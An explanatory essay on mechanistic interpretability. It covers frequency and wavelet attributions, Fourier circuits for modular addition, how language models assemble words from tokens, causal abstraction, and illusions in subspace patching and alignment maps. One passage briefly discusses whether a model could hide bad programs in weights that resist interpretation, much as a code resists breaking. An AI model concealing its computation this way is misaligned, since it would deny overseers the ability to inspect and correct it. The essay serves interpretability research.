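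Sorting ages into ranges is not invertible, though, so the classifier also received slightly different numbers. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) treats such a test as a comparison of two different inputs, so it can't isolate the effect of the explanation method. In the paper's own experiments with a frozen model, recoding age changed the predicted class in only 0.8–5.8% of cases, but the SHAP explanation changed materially in a large majority of cases.

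### Reading a signal by frequency

A single sample of a sound wave means little to a person, so a map of which samples mattered can be accurate and still explain nothing. Vielhaben, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable AI for Time Series via Virtual Inspection Layers*, deal with this by placing a transform $T$ and its inverse in front of a trained network:

$$f(x) = f\bigl(T^{-1}(T(x))\bigr).$$

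The transform and its inverse cancel, so the network receives its usual signal and needs no retraining. The transformed values are now nodes in the computational graph, so an attribution method can score them.

The method they mostly used is *layer-wise relevance propagation* (LRP). It starts with the output score and divides it backwards among the values that produced it, keeping the total the same at each layer. For $T$ they used the discrete Fourier transform, which writes a signal as a sum of waves of different frequencies. Let $R_n$ be the relevance of sample $x_n$, and let $c_{k,n}$ be the part of $x_n$ that wave $k$ supplies. The wave's relevance is then

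$$R_k = \sum_n \frac{c_{k,n}}{x_n} R_n.$$

The parts supplied by all the waves add up to $x_n$, so the total relevance doesn't change.

For example, suppose the function is $x_1 - x_2$ and the signal has two samples, $x_1 = 3$ and $x_2 = 1$, with relevances 3 and −1. The half-sum of the samples, 2, is the signal's constant part, and the half-difference, 1, is its alternating part. The half-sum contributes 2 to each sample, so its relevance is $\frac{2}{3}(3) + \frac{2}{1}(-1) = 0$. The half-difference contributes 1 to the first sample and −1 to the second, so its relevance is $\frac{1}{3}(3) + \frac{-1}{1}(-1) = 2$.

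To test the method on a task with a known answer, Vielhaben and colleagues trained a small network to report which of four frequencies were present in a synthetic signal. The network was right 99.9% of the time. In the time domain, relevance was spread almost evenly over the signal. In the frequency domain, the score for how much of the positive relevance fell on the right frequencies was 0.94. For a network trained on much noisier signals, it was 0.80. A method that used only the gradient scored 0.51 and 0.46, respectively.

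They also tried splitting the signal into short windows to show which frequencies matter and when. Short windows blur nearby frequencies together. The score on the low-noise task fell to 0.36 with windows a tenth of the signal's length, and was 0.80 with windows half its length.

On real recordings, the frequency view made several strategies visible:

- A network that classified speakers as male or female from raw sound relied on the voice's fundamental frequency and its harmonics. For female speakers, the most relevant bands were 182–255 Hz and 392–487 Hz.
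- The researchers trained a digit classifier on data in which only the spoken zeros had added noise. Its relevance was concentrated below 50 Hz, where the noise was. In the time domain, the only visible clue was some relevance at the silent start and end of the clip.
- For 44.3% of test heartbeats, the most relevant component for a heartbeat classifier was the average level of the signal, which is not among the characteristics cardiologists use.

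The noise result has the best support because it also has a behavioural test, in which the classifier labelled 98% of noisy clips as zero, whatever the digit. A comparable test of the heartbeat classifier would be to shift a whole recording up or down by a constant and check whether the predicted category changes.

It is harder to show that frequency is the *right* description. Vielhaben and colleagues deleted and restored features in each domain to see how quickly the prediction changed. They caution that setting a feature to zero can produce a signal unlike any real recording, and that the damage may differ between domains. They expect the time domain to be more informative when a signal's important events happen at particular moments.

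### Reading an image by scale

*One Wave To Explain Them All* (Kasmi, Brunetto and colleagues, 2024) represents images with *wavelets*, short waves that each have a position and a scale. Its Wavelet Attribution Method (WAM) rewrites the image as wavelet coefficients and computes the gradient of the class score with respect to each one. A pixel map can show that an elephant's trunk and ears matter, while WAM can also separate the fine skin texture from the medium-scale contours and the coarse outline at the same place.

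Kasmi and colleagues measured the probability of the predicted class as they added the most important features to a blank input (insertion) or removed them from the image (deletion). A good explanation has a high insertion score and a low deletion score. On 1,000 photographs, a version of WAM that averages gradients along a path from a blank input scored 0.447 on insertion and 0.049 on deletion. The corresponding pixel method scored 0.113 on both. As with sound, deletion may affect the two descriptions unequally, so the gap isn't a pure measure of which one suits the network better.

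Averages over 1,000 WAM explanations showed that networks trained to resist adversarial changes to images relied more on coarse scales than an ordinary network did. Earlier studies had reached the same conclusion by filtering frequencies out of images and retesting the networks.

The researcher still has to choose the wavelet, and that choice determines which structures stand out. *Learnable Time-Frequency Masks for Explaining Time-Series Classifiers* (2026) reviews another method, FLEXtime, which learns a mask over frequency bands for the whole signal, so it can show which bands matter but not when.

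### Addition on a circle

In the examples so far, people chose the transform because they find frequencies and scales easier to read. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) found a network whose own weights are simpler after a Fourier transform.

Nanda and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113, so that 100 + 50 gives 37. The network receives each number as an arbitrary token, so nothing in the input indicates that 5 is next to 6, or even that the tokens stand for quantities. The network still learned a structured embedding, which is a table with a vector for each number. When the researchers took the embedding's Fourier transform across the 113 numbers, only six of the 56 possible frequencies had a noticeable size. The rest of the network made significant use of five: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

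Each frequency $k$ places the numbers around a circle, with $a$ at the angle $wa$, where $w = 2\pi k/113$. Adding two numbers then means adding their angles, and going past 113 takes you back around the circle. The network does this as follows:

1. The embedding supplies $\cos(wa)$, $\sin(wa)$, $\cos(wb)$ and $\sin(wb)$.
2. The attention and MLP layers combine them through the identity $\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$ and the matching one for $\sin(w(a+b))$.
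3. The output weights give each candidate answer $c$ a score that is a weighted sum of $\cos(w(a+b-c))$ over the five frequencies. Each cosine reaches its maximum of 1 at the correct answer.

One frequency wouldn't separate the candidate answers well. At frequency 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 gets a cosine of 0.998, almost the same as the correct answer, but at frequency 35 it gets −0.990. Adding the cosines from all the frequencies gives the correct answer a clearly higher total than the others.

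Any table of numbers has a Fourier transform, so Nanda and colleagues had to show that the network uses these waves. They first approximated the weights that turn MLP activations into answer scores, using ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each key frequency. The error was below 0.55% of the weights' size. Along these directions, $\cos(w(a+b))$ and $\sin(w(a+b))$ explained 93–98% of the variation in the MLP activations. For 433 of the 512 individual MLP units, a simple formula in a single frequency explained over 85% of the variation.

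Removing any key frequency from the answer scores made performance significantly worse, while removing everything except the key frequencies reduced the loss by 70%. Removing the ten directions from the MLP activations raised the loss from about 0.0000002 to 5.27, which is worse than guessing uniformly among the 113 answers. The other directions evidently contribute little beyond noise.

The finding doesn't fully carry over to every network that learns modular addition. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reviews work in which different training settings led to different circuits. One-layer transformers used a handful of frequencies, but networks made only of a one-layer MLP used $\lfloor n/2 \rfloor$ for addition modulo $n$, which is all 56 when $n = 113$. The short list of frequencies that was the first clue in Nanda's network would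 be missing in such an MLP, so the evidence would have to come from something else, such as units that each follow one frequency. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) studies how training produces Fourier features from random starting weights in two-layer networks.

### Words from token pieces

Language models receive text as tokens, an encoding that is awkward for people to interpret and apparently also for the model's later layers to use. Llama-2-7b's tokenizer splits "northeastern" into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern", none of which means north or east. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues, 2024) trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's activations, to identify the current token and its neighbours. At the last token of a multi-token word or name, the probes' accuracy at identifying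 the word's pieces dropped sharply in the early layers. Other tokens didn't show this drop.

If a linear probe can't recover a word's pieces, a later layer might still be able to. In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) looked for the representation that replaces the pieces. They took words that normally have their own token and split them, such as "cats" into "ca" and "ts", then compared the vector at the last piece with the model's input embeddings. At layer 15 of Llama2-7B, the closest embedding was that of the original whole word for more than 80% of words.

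Words that always take several tokens have no entry in that table. For these, Kaplan and colleagues inserted the vector for the word's last token into a new prompt that asked the model to repeat the word. With vectors from layers 5–7, the model produced the full word in 64% of cases, although it had never received such a vector as input. They also added these vectors to the model's vocabulary, so that a single vector could replace several tokens, and the model predicted text as well as before or slightly better. But the model never produced 22.6% of the multi-token words, whichever layer the vector came from, so it may not assemble every word this way.

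In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) used activation patching to trace how a model assembles a word from its pieces. They split "poor" into "po" and "or", and "error" into "err" and "or". The second piece is the same, so any difference at that position must come from the first. Near the end of the model, they compared the vector at the second piece with the vector that the unsplit word produces. The two vectors' directions matched closely for "poor" (0.91, where 1 is a perfect match) but much more weakly for "error" (0.48).

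They then ran the failed word with one attention output, in the second of Llama2-7B's 32 blocks, replaced by the output from the successful word. Over 6,409 such pairs, this moved the result 53% of the way to the successful word's representation. The same patch closed only 6.2% of the gap for ordinary two-word phrases such as "the cat" and "a cat", against 50.8% for split words on a comparable measure.

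When the first piece was the same and the second differed, as in "fo/lder" and "fo/od", patching attention closed only 1% of the gap, while patching the MLP in the same block closed 53%. Attention evidently brings a signal from the earlier piece, and the MLP combines it with the current one. Busigin and Pinter found both steps in all twelve models they tested. Most of this processing spanned one to five layers in models that encode positions by rotating vectors, and five to ten in models that learn a separate vector for each position.

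The method compares each word with a single-token version of it, so it can't test rare words and names that always take several tokens. It is still unknown whether the model assembles those in the same way.

An inspection layer undoes its transform before the network receives the signal, whereas splitting a word differently gives the network a different token list, for which it compensates imperfectly. In *Broken Tokens?* (2025), models that received the same text split into tokens at random kept 93.4% (Qwen-2.5), 87.7% (Llama-3.1) and 73.1% (OLMo-2) of their normal performance. The loss also depends on the language, as the title of *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) indicates.

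For a circuit study, this affects where to place the input nodes. A circuit that starts from the tokens has to include the early steps that assemble words. The researcher can leave those steps out by starting instead from the vectors at each word's last token after the first several layers, provided that the model has assembled the words by then.

### Computing on encrypted inputs

*Homomorphic encryption* lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers and produce an encrypted answer. Suppose a client wants a server to add 100 and 50 modulo 113 without revealing them. The client adds a single-use secret random number to each, say 60 and 80, and sends the results, 47 and 17. The server adds these to get 64. The client subtracts the sum of the secrets, which is 27 modulo 113, and gets the right answer, 37. Every number the server handled could have come from any input. Practical schemes also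 support multiplication, which a neural network needs.

*Crypto-Nets* (2014) was an early application of computing on encrypted data to neural networks. The data owner encrypts the input, and the service returns an encrypted prediction that it can't read. Such methods were slow and limited for years. According to *Low Latency Privacy Preserving Inference* (2018), a 2016 system called CryptoNets took 205 seconds to classify a handwritten digit. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (2026) reports running all 32 layers of Llama 3 8B on an encrypted 128-token input in 366.4 seconds on one graphics processor.

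The encryption supports addition and multiplication but not activation functions such as ReLU. CryptoNets replaced these functions with squaring, and the Llama system uses polynomial approximations. Such replacements usually change slightly what the model computes. A faithful comparison therefore uses the adapted network run without encryption, which computes the same function as the encrypted network apart from small numerical errors.

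A researcher with the key could decrypt the values at any layer and study them like ordinary activations. The encrypted values still separate the input from the output, but without the key nobody can read them, so they don't meet the second requirement for an intermediate representation. The server could do activation patching by copying encrypted values between two runs that use the same key, but it couldn't see the effect, because in systems such as *MOAI* (2026) the server learns neither the inputs nor the outputs.

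Encryption hides the individual run, but a server operator with readable weights can still analyse them, as Nanda and colleagues did with the embedding table, or run the model on their own inputs. Interpretation would be much harder if the weights themselves contained an encrypted program. In a LessWrong post she describes as handwavy, Nina accepts that interpreting a network could in theory be as hard as breaking a code. She doubts that ordinary training produces such networks, and expects that even a model that came to hide bad programs this way would probably have been interpretable earlier in training.

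### Which recodings belong to the network?

Nina also argues that the best description of a signal inside a network depends on the components that use it, since training never optimised the signal for human readers. She suggests finding the few directions that each block of weights responds to, one block at a time. For the function $x_1 - x_2$, this method picks out the half-difference, because with weights 1 and −1, raising both inputs equally leaves the output unchanged. The method gives no reason to choose the half-sum to complete the description, and $x_1$ would do that just as well.

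Vielhaben and Nanda both used the Fourier transform, but with different justifications. Nanda and colleagues found that weights were nearly zero outside a few frequencies, and that ablating one set of directions destroyed performance while ablating the rest improved it. The frequency maps from Vielhaben and colleagues redistribute the relevance scores exactly, but they can be computed for any network that takes a waveform, including one that only detects a click at a particular moment. By themselves, neither these maps nor the wavelet maps are evidence that any layer computes such features. Both are still useful for spotting a shortcut, which the researcher can then test by changing the input.

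The word vectors in language models are closer to the modular-addition case. Researchers start from a human idea, the word, when they look for these vectors, but the patching results show that particular components build them, and the model can use them as inputs. The evidence is weaker than for modular addition because it covers only some words and doesn't account for everything else represented at the same position.

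A recoding can make a task simple by doing the computation itself, so simplicity alone doesn't justify it. For example, we could describe the two numbers in the addition task as $a$ and $a + b$ modulo 113. This is invertible, since subtracting $a$ recovers $b$, but it makes the task trivial because the second number is already the answer. In Nanda's network, the embedding handles $a$ and $b$ separately, and the sum appears only after attention and the MLP have combined them. An explanation that starts from the recoded inputs would describe the researcher's transform instead of the network's computation, so it matters how much computation a recoding is allowed to do.

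## Do the inputs and outputs determine what lies between them?

They don't, even in a network that does only linear arithmetic. Suppose a network multiplies its input $x$ by a matrix $A$ and then multiplies the result by a matrix $B$. You can insert any invertible matrix $M$ and its inverse between the two steps without changing the output:

$$y = BAx = (BM^{-1})(MA)x.$$

The network with weights $MA$ and $BM^{-1}$ computes the same function as the original, but its intermediate values are different. For example, suppose $A$ passes on $x_1$ and $x_2$ unchanged and $B$ adds them. If $M$ replaces two numbers with their sum and difference, the new network computes $x_1 + x_2$ in its first step, and its second step only copies the result. The original doesn't add until its second step, but no test of inputs and outputs can tell the two networks apart.

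Nonlinear units allow less freedom, but some remains. The four-bit network computed XOR as $\text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) + \text{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1)$. For bits, $x_1 + x_2 - 2\,\text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$ gives the same answers. In the first version, each unit detects whether one particular bit is 1 and the other is 0. The second version counts the 1s and subtracts 2 if both bits are 1.

A researcher can read or change any value in the network. It is harder to tell whether this full access leaves only one explanation. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) calls this the question of *identifiability*, a statistical term for whether data and assumptions together determine a model's parameters uniquely.

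### Counting the explanations of a tiny network

Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR. The network was small enough for them to enumerate every possible circuit. They ran each circuit on its own, with the rest of the network deleted, and 85 circuits produced the correct output for every input.

They then looked for logic gates that matched the activations of each unit in a circuit, working layer by layer. One unit can match several gates. Suppose a unit's activation equals the number of 1s in the input. The unit computes OR if you count anything above 0.5 as "true", and AND if you count only values above 1.5. A reading also has to fit the units that come later, which rules some out, but each circuit still had 535.8 valid readings on average, for a total of 45,543.

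They also searched in the opposite direction, starting from an algorithm and looking for it in the network. XOR can be written in 56 ways using AND, OR and negation to a depth of three, and they tested two of these by hand. They used the *interchange intervention*, which is activation patching applied to the algorithm and the network in parallel. You replace one of the algorithm's intermediate values with its value on another input, patch the corresponding units in the network in the same way, and compare the two outputs. *Interchange intervention accuracy* (IIA) is the share of cases in which the outputs agree. Even without redundant versions, 159 mappings between algorithm and units had an IIA of 100%, including at least one for each algorithm.

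These totals overstate the number of competing explanations. Adding an edge that makes no difference to a working circuit gives another working circuit. Méloux and colleagues also count the same algorithm in two different places as two explanations. The success of both algorithms is harder to dismiss, because they describe different intermediate steps.

Méloux and colleagues trained networks with two to five units in each hidden layer on single logic gates. As the layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit reading, and fewer than 2% had exactly one mapping. The circuit figures are lower bounds because the search skipped circuits that kept more than 70% of the network.

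Training a network on several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, presumably because each unit had more to compute. The effect was statistically significant only up to four gates. Training to a lower loss or adding noise to the inputs may also change the number, but Méloux and colleagues doubt that training conditions alone can remove the problem.

Méloux and colleagues also tried a larger network, which distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s using 784 input pixels and five hidden layers. They cut it at the third hidden layer, which has only three units, and treated the part after the cut as a separate network with those three units as its inputs. This small network contained 3,209 valid circuits. Combining any of them with the complete first part gives a valid circuit for the full network, so the full network has at least that many too. The ambiguity therefore remained with realistic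 data, although the part they searched was still tiny. It is unknown whether large language models have the same problem, but Méloux and colleagues argue that anyone who expects it to disappear with scale should explain why.

### Matching a network to an algorithm

The theory behind interchange interventions is *causal abstraction*. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if a translation between them survives intervention. In the notation of Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*,

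$$\tau(\text{Run}(N_i)) = \text{Run}(A_{\omega(i)}).$$

On the left, you intervene on the network $N$ with $i$, run it, and translate its state into the algorithm's variables with $\tau$. On the right, you translate $i$ with $\omega$ and run the algorithm $A$ under the translated intervention. The two results must be equal for every permitted intervention.

In the four-bit network, $a$ and $b$ each have their own unit, so patching a unit has the same effect as changing that variable in the algorithm. Suppose training had instead produced a network whose two units held $(a+b)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(b-a)/\sqrt{2}$. No single unit would correspond to $a$, and patching either unit would change both variables. But rotating the coordinates by 45 degrees recovers $a$ and $b$, and you can then patch them separately.

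The rotation here is an *alignment map*, the rule that translates activations into the algorithm's variables. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced a method for learning one, called *distributed alignment search* (DAS):

1. Propose an algorithm, and choose a layer and how many coordinates each variable will occupy.
2. Take pairs of inputs, replace a variable's value for one input with its value for the other, and record the algorithm's answer.
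3. Run the network on the first input. At the chosen layer, rotate the activations, replace the chosen coordinates with those from the second input, rotate back, and finish the run.
4. Adjust the rotation by gradient descent until the network's outputs match the algorithm's answers.
5. Measure IIA on new pairs.

How people use the network determines how to translate its inputs and outputs, but translating everything between them requires experiments like these.

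A standard test case is the *hierarchical equality* task. The network receives four objects and must determine whether the first two have the same relation (same or different) as the last two. An obvious algorithm compares the objects in each pair and then compares the results. Geiger and colleagues report that earlier work found no groups of units corresponding to the two pair comparisons in a trained network. They also report that rotating a hidden layer was enough to reveal them.

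An alignment with a high score may not be the only one. According to *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026), the set of alignments between a given pair of models is not unique. Agreement under interventions also does not by itself locate each of the algorithm's variables in the network, according to *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026).

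### What an unrestricted map can do

DAS traditionally allows only rotations, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the alignment map can be any invertible function. They proved that every algorithm for a task then aligns perfectly with every network that solves it, under five assumptions:

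1. The set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for text.
2. Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
3. At every layer, some activations would produce each possible output.
4. The algorithm fits into the network, with its steps in the right order and at least one unit per layer to spare.
5. The network solves the task.

The result depends mainly on the second assumption. Because the activations identify the input, an unrestricted map can determine the input from them, calculate the value the algorithm would have at that step, and put this value in a separate coordinate. The spare coordinates keep the rest of the information. When a researcher changes the value, the map translates the new state into activations that give the algorithm's answer, and the third assumption guarantees that such activations exist. The map itself has done the computation, just as recoding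 the inputs as $a$ and $a + b$ would do the addition.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that anyone can find such a map in practice. To test whether this is possible, Sutter and colleagues replaced the rotation in DAS with an invertible neural network. On hierarchical equality, rotations gave much lower IIA at the third layer than at earlier ones, which seemed to show where the network stores the two comparisons. The nonlinear map gave almost perfect IIA at every layer, so the results no longer indicated where the comparisons are stored. The most complex maps also reached over 80% IIA on networks with random weights.

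They then studied indirect object identification in Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The proposed algorithm used a single intermediate variable to record whether the first or the second name was repeated, then answered with the other name. Only the two larger models learned the task, but nonlinear maps aligned the algorithm with models of every size, and the alignment was perfect even for untrained models. The theorem doesn't guarantee an alignment with untrained models, because they don't solve the task.

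Training still affected how complex the map had to be. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task around step 3,000. An eight-layer map had near-perfect IIA from the start, simpler nonlinear maps reached it later, and the IIA of linear maps rose roughly in step with the model's accuracy. This suggests that linear maps reveal something the model has learned. Sutter and colleagues share this intuition but say they can't justify it formally. But the IIA of linear maps sometimes exceeded the model's accuracy, so the maps may have learned part of the task themselves.

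In another hierarchical equality experiment, the algorithm's only intermediate step was to copy the first object. IIA stayed near 50% with every kind of map, including the nonlinear one. The object's identity did seem to be present in the activations, so Sutter and colleagues attribute this result to the limited capacity of their map. A perfect map can therefore exist but be hard to learn.

### Putnam's argument and Chalmers's reply

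The philosopher Hilary Putnam raised a similar problem in 1988, when he argued that every ordinary open physical system implements every finite-state automaton, an abstract machine that moves between a fixed set of states. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) explains that his construction relabels the system's physical states after the fact. If a wall passes through a series of physical states over a minute, you can label each one with the state the automaton would be in at that step. The wall then counts as implementing the automaton, but only because you chose the labels to fit.

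David Chalmers replied in 1996 that a physical system must do more than match one sequence of states to implement an abstract machine. He required each of the several components of the machine's state to correspond to a separate part of the system, and the causal relations among those parts to mirror the machine's rules, including what would have happened in other states. A labelled wall fails this test because the labels don't specify what the wall would have done if "state 1" had been different.

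Geiger and colleagues consider Sutter's theorem a stronger version of Putnam's argument because it applies to an account that already includes Chalmers's kind of causal requirement. An unrestricted alignment map gives correct predictions about interventions, so requiring the right counterfactuals doesn't exclude it, and the mapping itself must also meet some standard.

An unusual circuit for hierarchical equality illustrates the issue. One node compares the first pair, and another computes the final answer directly from all four objects. No node compares the second pair, but you can work out that result from the final answer and the result for the first pair, so an invertible translation produces the missing variable. To change the translated variable for the first pair without changing the second, you would have to replace the functions of two nodes in the circuit instead of setting one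 value.

Geiger and colleagues accept that the unusual circuit implements the standard algorithm, but they deny that this always makes the algorithm a good explanation. They think an explanation should also help predict behaviour beyond the cases already tested.

### Control tasks

Researchers who use probes also had to decide how powerful their tools should be. A complex probe might recover a word's part of speech because the network represents it, or because the probe has memorised which words are nouns. John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a check in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). They gave each word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same wherever the word occurred. Because the labels are random, a probe can predict them only by memorising them. They defined a probe's *selectivity* as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this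 control task.

Suppose a large probe scores 97% on parts of speech and 93% on the random labels, while a linear probe scores 96% and 70%. The large probe is slightly more accurate on parts of speech, but the linear probe's result is better evidence about the network.

Control tasks can also be used with alignment maps, as in work that Sutter and colleagues cite. Aligning an algorithm with a randomly initialised network is a similar control. If the same kind of map scores 100% on both the trained and the untrained network, the score is no evidence that training produced the algorithm. Control tasks can therefore help reject a weak result, but they don't determine how large the difference in scores should be. Researchers never agreed on how complex probes should be, either.

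### The dispute over subspace patching

Controls of this kind target maps that are too powerful. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed that even patching along a single direction can mislead. Their illusion combines two directions in activation space. One is *disconnected*, meaning that it differs between the two inputs but has no effect on the output. The other is *dormant*. It could affect the output but has the same value on both inputs. The misleading direction is halfway between them:

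$$v = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2}}(v_{\text{disconnected}} + v_{\text{dormant}}).$$

Suppose a network receives a number $x$ and has three hidden units with activations $(x, 0, x)$. Its output is $2h_2 + h_3$, which equals $x$. The first unit is disconnected from the output and the second is dormant, so the output comes entirely from the third. If we run the network on $x = 1$ and patch along $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ from a run on $x = 5$, the first two units each increase by 2. The activations become $(3, 2, 1)$, and the output becomes $4 + 1 = 5$. The direction seems to carry $x$, although the network never uses it for that. If we instead patch the first two units completely, they become 5 and 0, and the output stays at 1.

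Makelov and colleagues observed this pattern on indirect object identification. Using DAS, they found a direction in an MLP layer that seemed to encode the positions of the names, although earlier circuit work had found that the layer contributes almost nothing to the task. According to *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026), patching along this direction reduced the logit difference by 46.7%, while patching the whole layer gave −8% on the same measure. Makelov and colleagues expect such directions in every MLP layer between two components that exchange a feature through the residual stream.

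The problem also affects fact editing, which changes a model's weights so that it gives a new answer about, for example, where a landmark is. Makelov and colleagues showed that patching along one direction is roughly equivalent to a simple edit of the weights. An edit can therefore succeed by activating a dormant pathway, even in a layer that doesn't store the fact. This would explain an earlier finding that edits work about as well in layers that don't appear to store the fact as in layers that do.

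Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that such directions aren't necessarily illusions. According to *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026), their argument is that a real feature may lie partly along directions that later components ignore. An early component can write the feature along one direction while a later component reads along a somewhat different one, so part of what the early component wrote has no effect. Wu and colleagues also argued that the directions DAS finds remain useful for predicting and controlling the model.

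The reply shows that having a disconnected part doesn't prove a direction is spurious. In the three-unit example, though, the stronger objection is that the second unit never varies in normal use, and only the patch makes it carry information about $x$. A direction can also look suspicious if patching it has a larger effect than patching the whole layer, but this isn't decisive. *Whose Effect Is It?* notes that a direction Makelov and colleagues had validated by other experiments also had a larger effect than patching everything at the same site. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that two real pathways could also cancel out when a researcher patches the whole layer, although they think this is unlikely to happen in so many layers.

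### A pathway that isn't dormant

Sutter, Yao and colleagues extended the problem to directions that the model does use, but for unrelated purposes. An ordinary language model chooses "is" or "are" according to whether the subject is singular or plural. Its activations also separate "man" from "woman", because it uses that distinction for other predictions. A suitable map can link the two directions, so that patching from a sentence about a woman makes the model produce a plural verb. Someone who looked only at the intervention would conclude that the model uses gender to choose verb number. Sutter, Yao and colleagues call such a result a *parasite feature*.

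An invertible linear map can provably always falsely link an input feature to an output if one direction separates the inputs cleanly enough and another controls the output. In practice, a much more restricted map was enough. It consisted of a rotation followed by a linear transformation of only two coordinates, and in Pythia-1b it found the false connection between gender and verb number.

The same kind of map also produced a plausible result that was probably wrong. When Llama-3.1-8B adds 27 and 64, it might use a variable that records whether to carry a 1 from the units to the tens. Rotations alone could not find this variable, but the slightly more flexible map seemed to. Patching the apparent variable changed the answer by 10, as the carrying algorithm predicts.

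Sutter, Yao and colleagues then moved activations to different points in the two-dimensional space they had found with the map. One direction separated sums that carry from sums that don't. Moving along a perpendicular direction raised or lowered the answer by 10. The model's ordinary activations for both kinds of sum lay in the region between the increase and the decrease, where the answer didn't change. For real subject–verb agreement, by contrast, activations for singular and plural sentences lay in the regions that produced singular and plural verbs, respectively.

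Removing the two-dimensional space lowered accuracy on two-digit addition from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random spaces of the same size left it at about 99.1%. The model therefore hardly needs the supposed carry variable for addition. Sutter, Yao and colleagues point out that other components may have compensated for the loss. The ablation alone therefore doesn't prove that the variable is spurious, but together with the geometry it makes a strong case.

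### Two explanations of group multiplication

The two sides in the Makelov exchange disagreed about what an intervention meant. Researchers have also proposed different algorithms to explain the same kind of trained network, one that learns a *group operation*. A group operation combines two elements into a third, as in modular addition or carrying out two permutations in succession.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda argued in *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) that these networks generalise the circular method from modular addition. In their account, the network represents each element as a matrix, multiplies the matrices for the two inputs, and gives the highest score to the element whose matrix matches the product. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations.

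In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023), Stander and colleagues examined networks trained on permutations of five and six objects and reached a different conclusion. They described circuits based on *cosets*, which are sets of permutations that share a property, such as moving position 1 to position 3. If one permutation moves position 1 to position 3 and the next moves 3 to 5, the combination must move 1 to 5. For five objects, this narrows the answer from 120 possible permutations to 24, and a few such facts together leave only one.

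The same evidence could support both accounts. You can write a permutation as a matrix in which a 1 shows where each position goes. A unit that detects "1 goes to 3" tracks membership of a coset and also reads one entry of the matrix.

A later paper by Wilson Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, *Unifying and Verifying Mechanistic Interpretations* (2024), found structure that both earlier explanations had missed and used it to move towards a common one. It also tested whether each explanation could be used to prove a minimum accuracy for the network with less computation than checking every input. The new explanation gave strong guarantees for many of the networks trained on permutations of five objects, but the earlier ones on their own gave no useful guarantee. This stricter test showed that neither earlier explanation was as complete as its evidence had suggested.

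### Does it matter if there are several explanations?

One reply is that an explanation only has to be useful. Méloux and colleagues compare this to classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations describe different underlying quantities but predict the same results. If two circuits both let an engineer predict and control a behaviour, the engineer may not need to choose between them. This reply is reasonable when the purpose is narrow and stated in advance. It works less well for the carry variable, which controls the tens digit under patching but explains little about how the model adds, so anyone who used it to predict how an ablation would affect the model's arithmetic would be wrong.

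Another reply is to prefer the simplest explanation or map. The Pythia results partly support this, since linear maps followed the model's learning while complex maps fitted everything from the start. But in experiments by Méloux and colleagues, simplicity did not single out one explanation. They also question whether one extra node is a good reason to reject an entirely different explanation. Parasite features show that even a nearly rotational map can be wrong.

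A strict limit on maps can also exclude real representations. Geiger and colleagues describe small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences of symbols. A symbol's identity determines the direction of a vector, and its place in the sequence determines the vector's size. The vectors for the same symbol at two places lie along a single line, so no linear map can separate them.

The most promising option is to require several kinds of evidence that could fail independently. Palumbo and colleagues propose four conditions for a valid interpretation. Each step of the proposed algorithm must match the corresponding step of the network, and each sequence of steps from the beginning must match as well. The network's output must also stay almost the same when either a single step of the algorithm or a sequence of steps from its beginning replaces the corresponding part of the network.

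The conditions on sequences matter because small errors accumulate. If each of ten steps is right 99% of the time and the errors are independent, all ten are right only about 90% of the time. Palumbo and colleagues note that the original study of modular addition gave the kind of evidence required for single steps, but not the kind required for sequences. They also object that IIA compares only outputs and so doesn't directly check whether the internal states match.

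Even these conditions don't guarantee a unique answer, because they don't limit how complex the map between the network and the algorithm can be. A map that computes the algorithm's values itself, rather than reading them from the network, could also meet them. The conditions need to be combined with controls on untrained networks, ablation of the supposed variable, and tests on inputs not used to find the map.

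Geiger and colleagues give the most weight to such new inputs. If a child solves hierarchical equality with shapes and faces by comparing each pair, the same method should work with shapes and arrows. There is no reason to expect an alignment map that depends on the particular training inputs to work on new ones. When Sutter and colleagues trained their nonlinear maps on one set of names and tested them on another, IIA was low.

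## What is missed when part of the network is treated as given?

A researcher who studies one part of a network has to supply the values that the rest of the network would have sent it. Those values become extra inputs. If the researcher holds them fixed, they can't appear in the explanation, however much the output depends on them. In the four-bit network, for example, freezing $b$ at either value hides that the output unit computes AND.

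### Freezing attention

In language models, researchers often freeze attention. An attention head has two parts. The QK circuit scores each position the head can read by comparing a *query* vector from the current position with a *key* vector from that position, then converts the scores into weights that add up to 1. The OV circuit adds up *value* vectors from the same positions, each multiplied by its weight.

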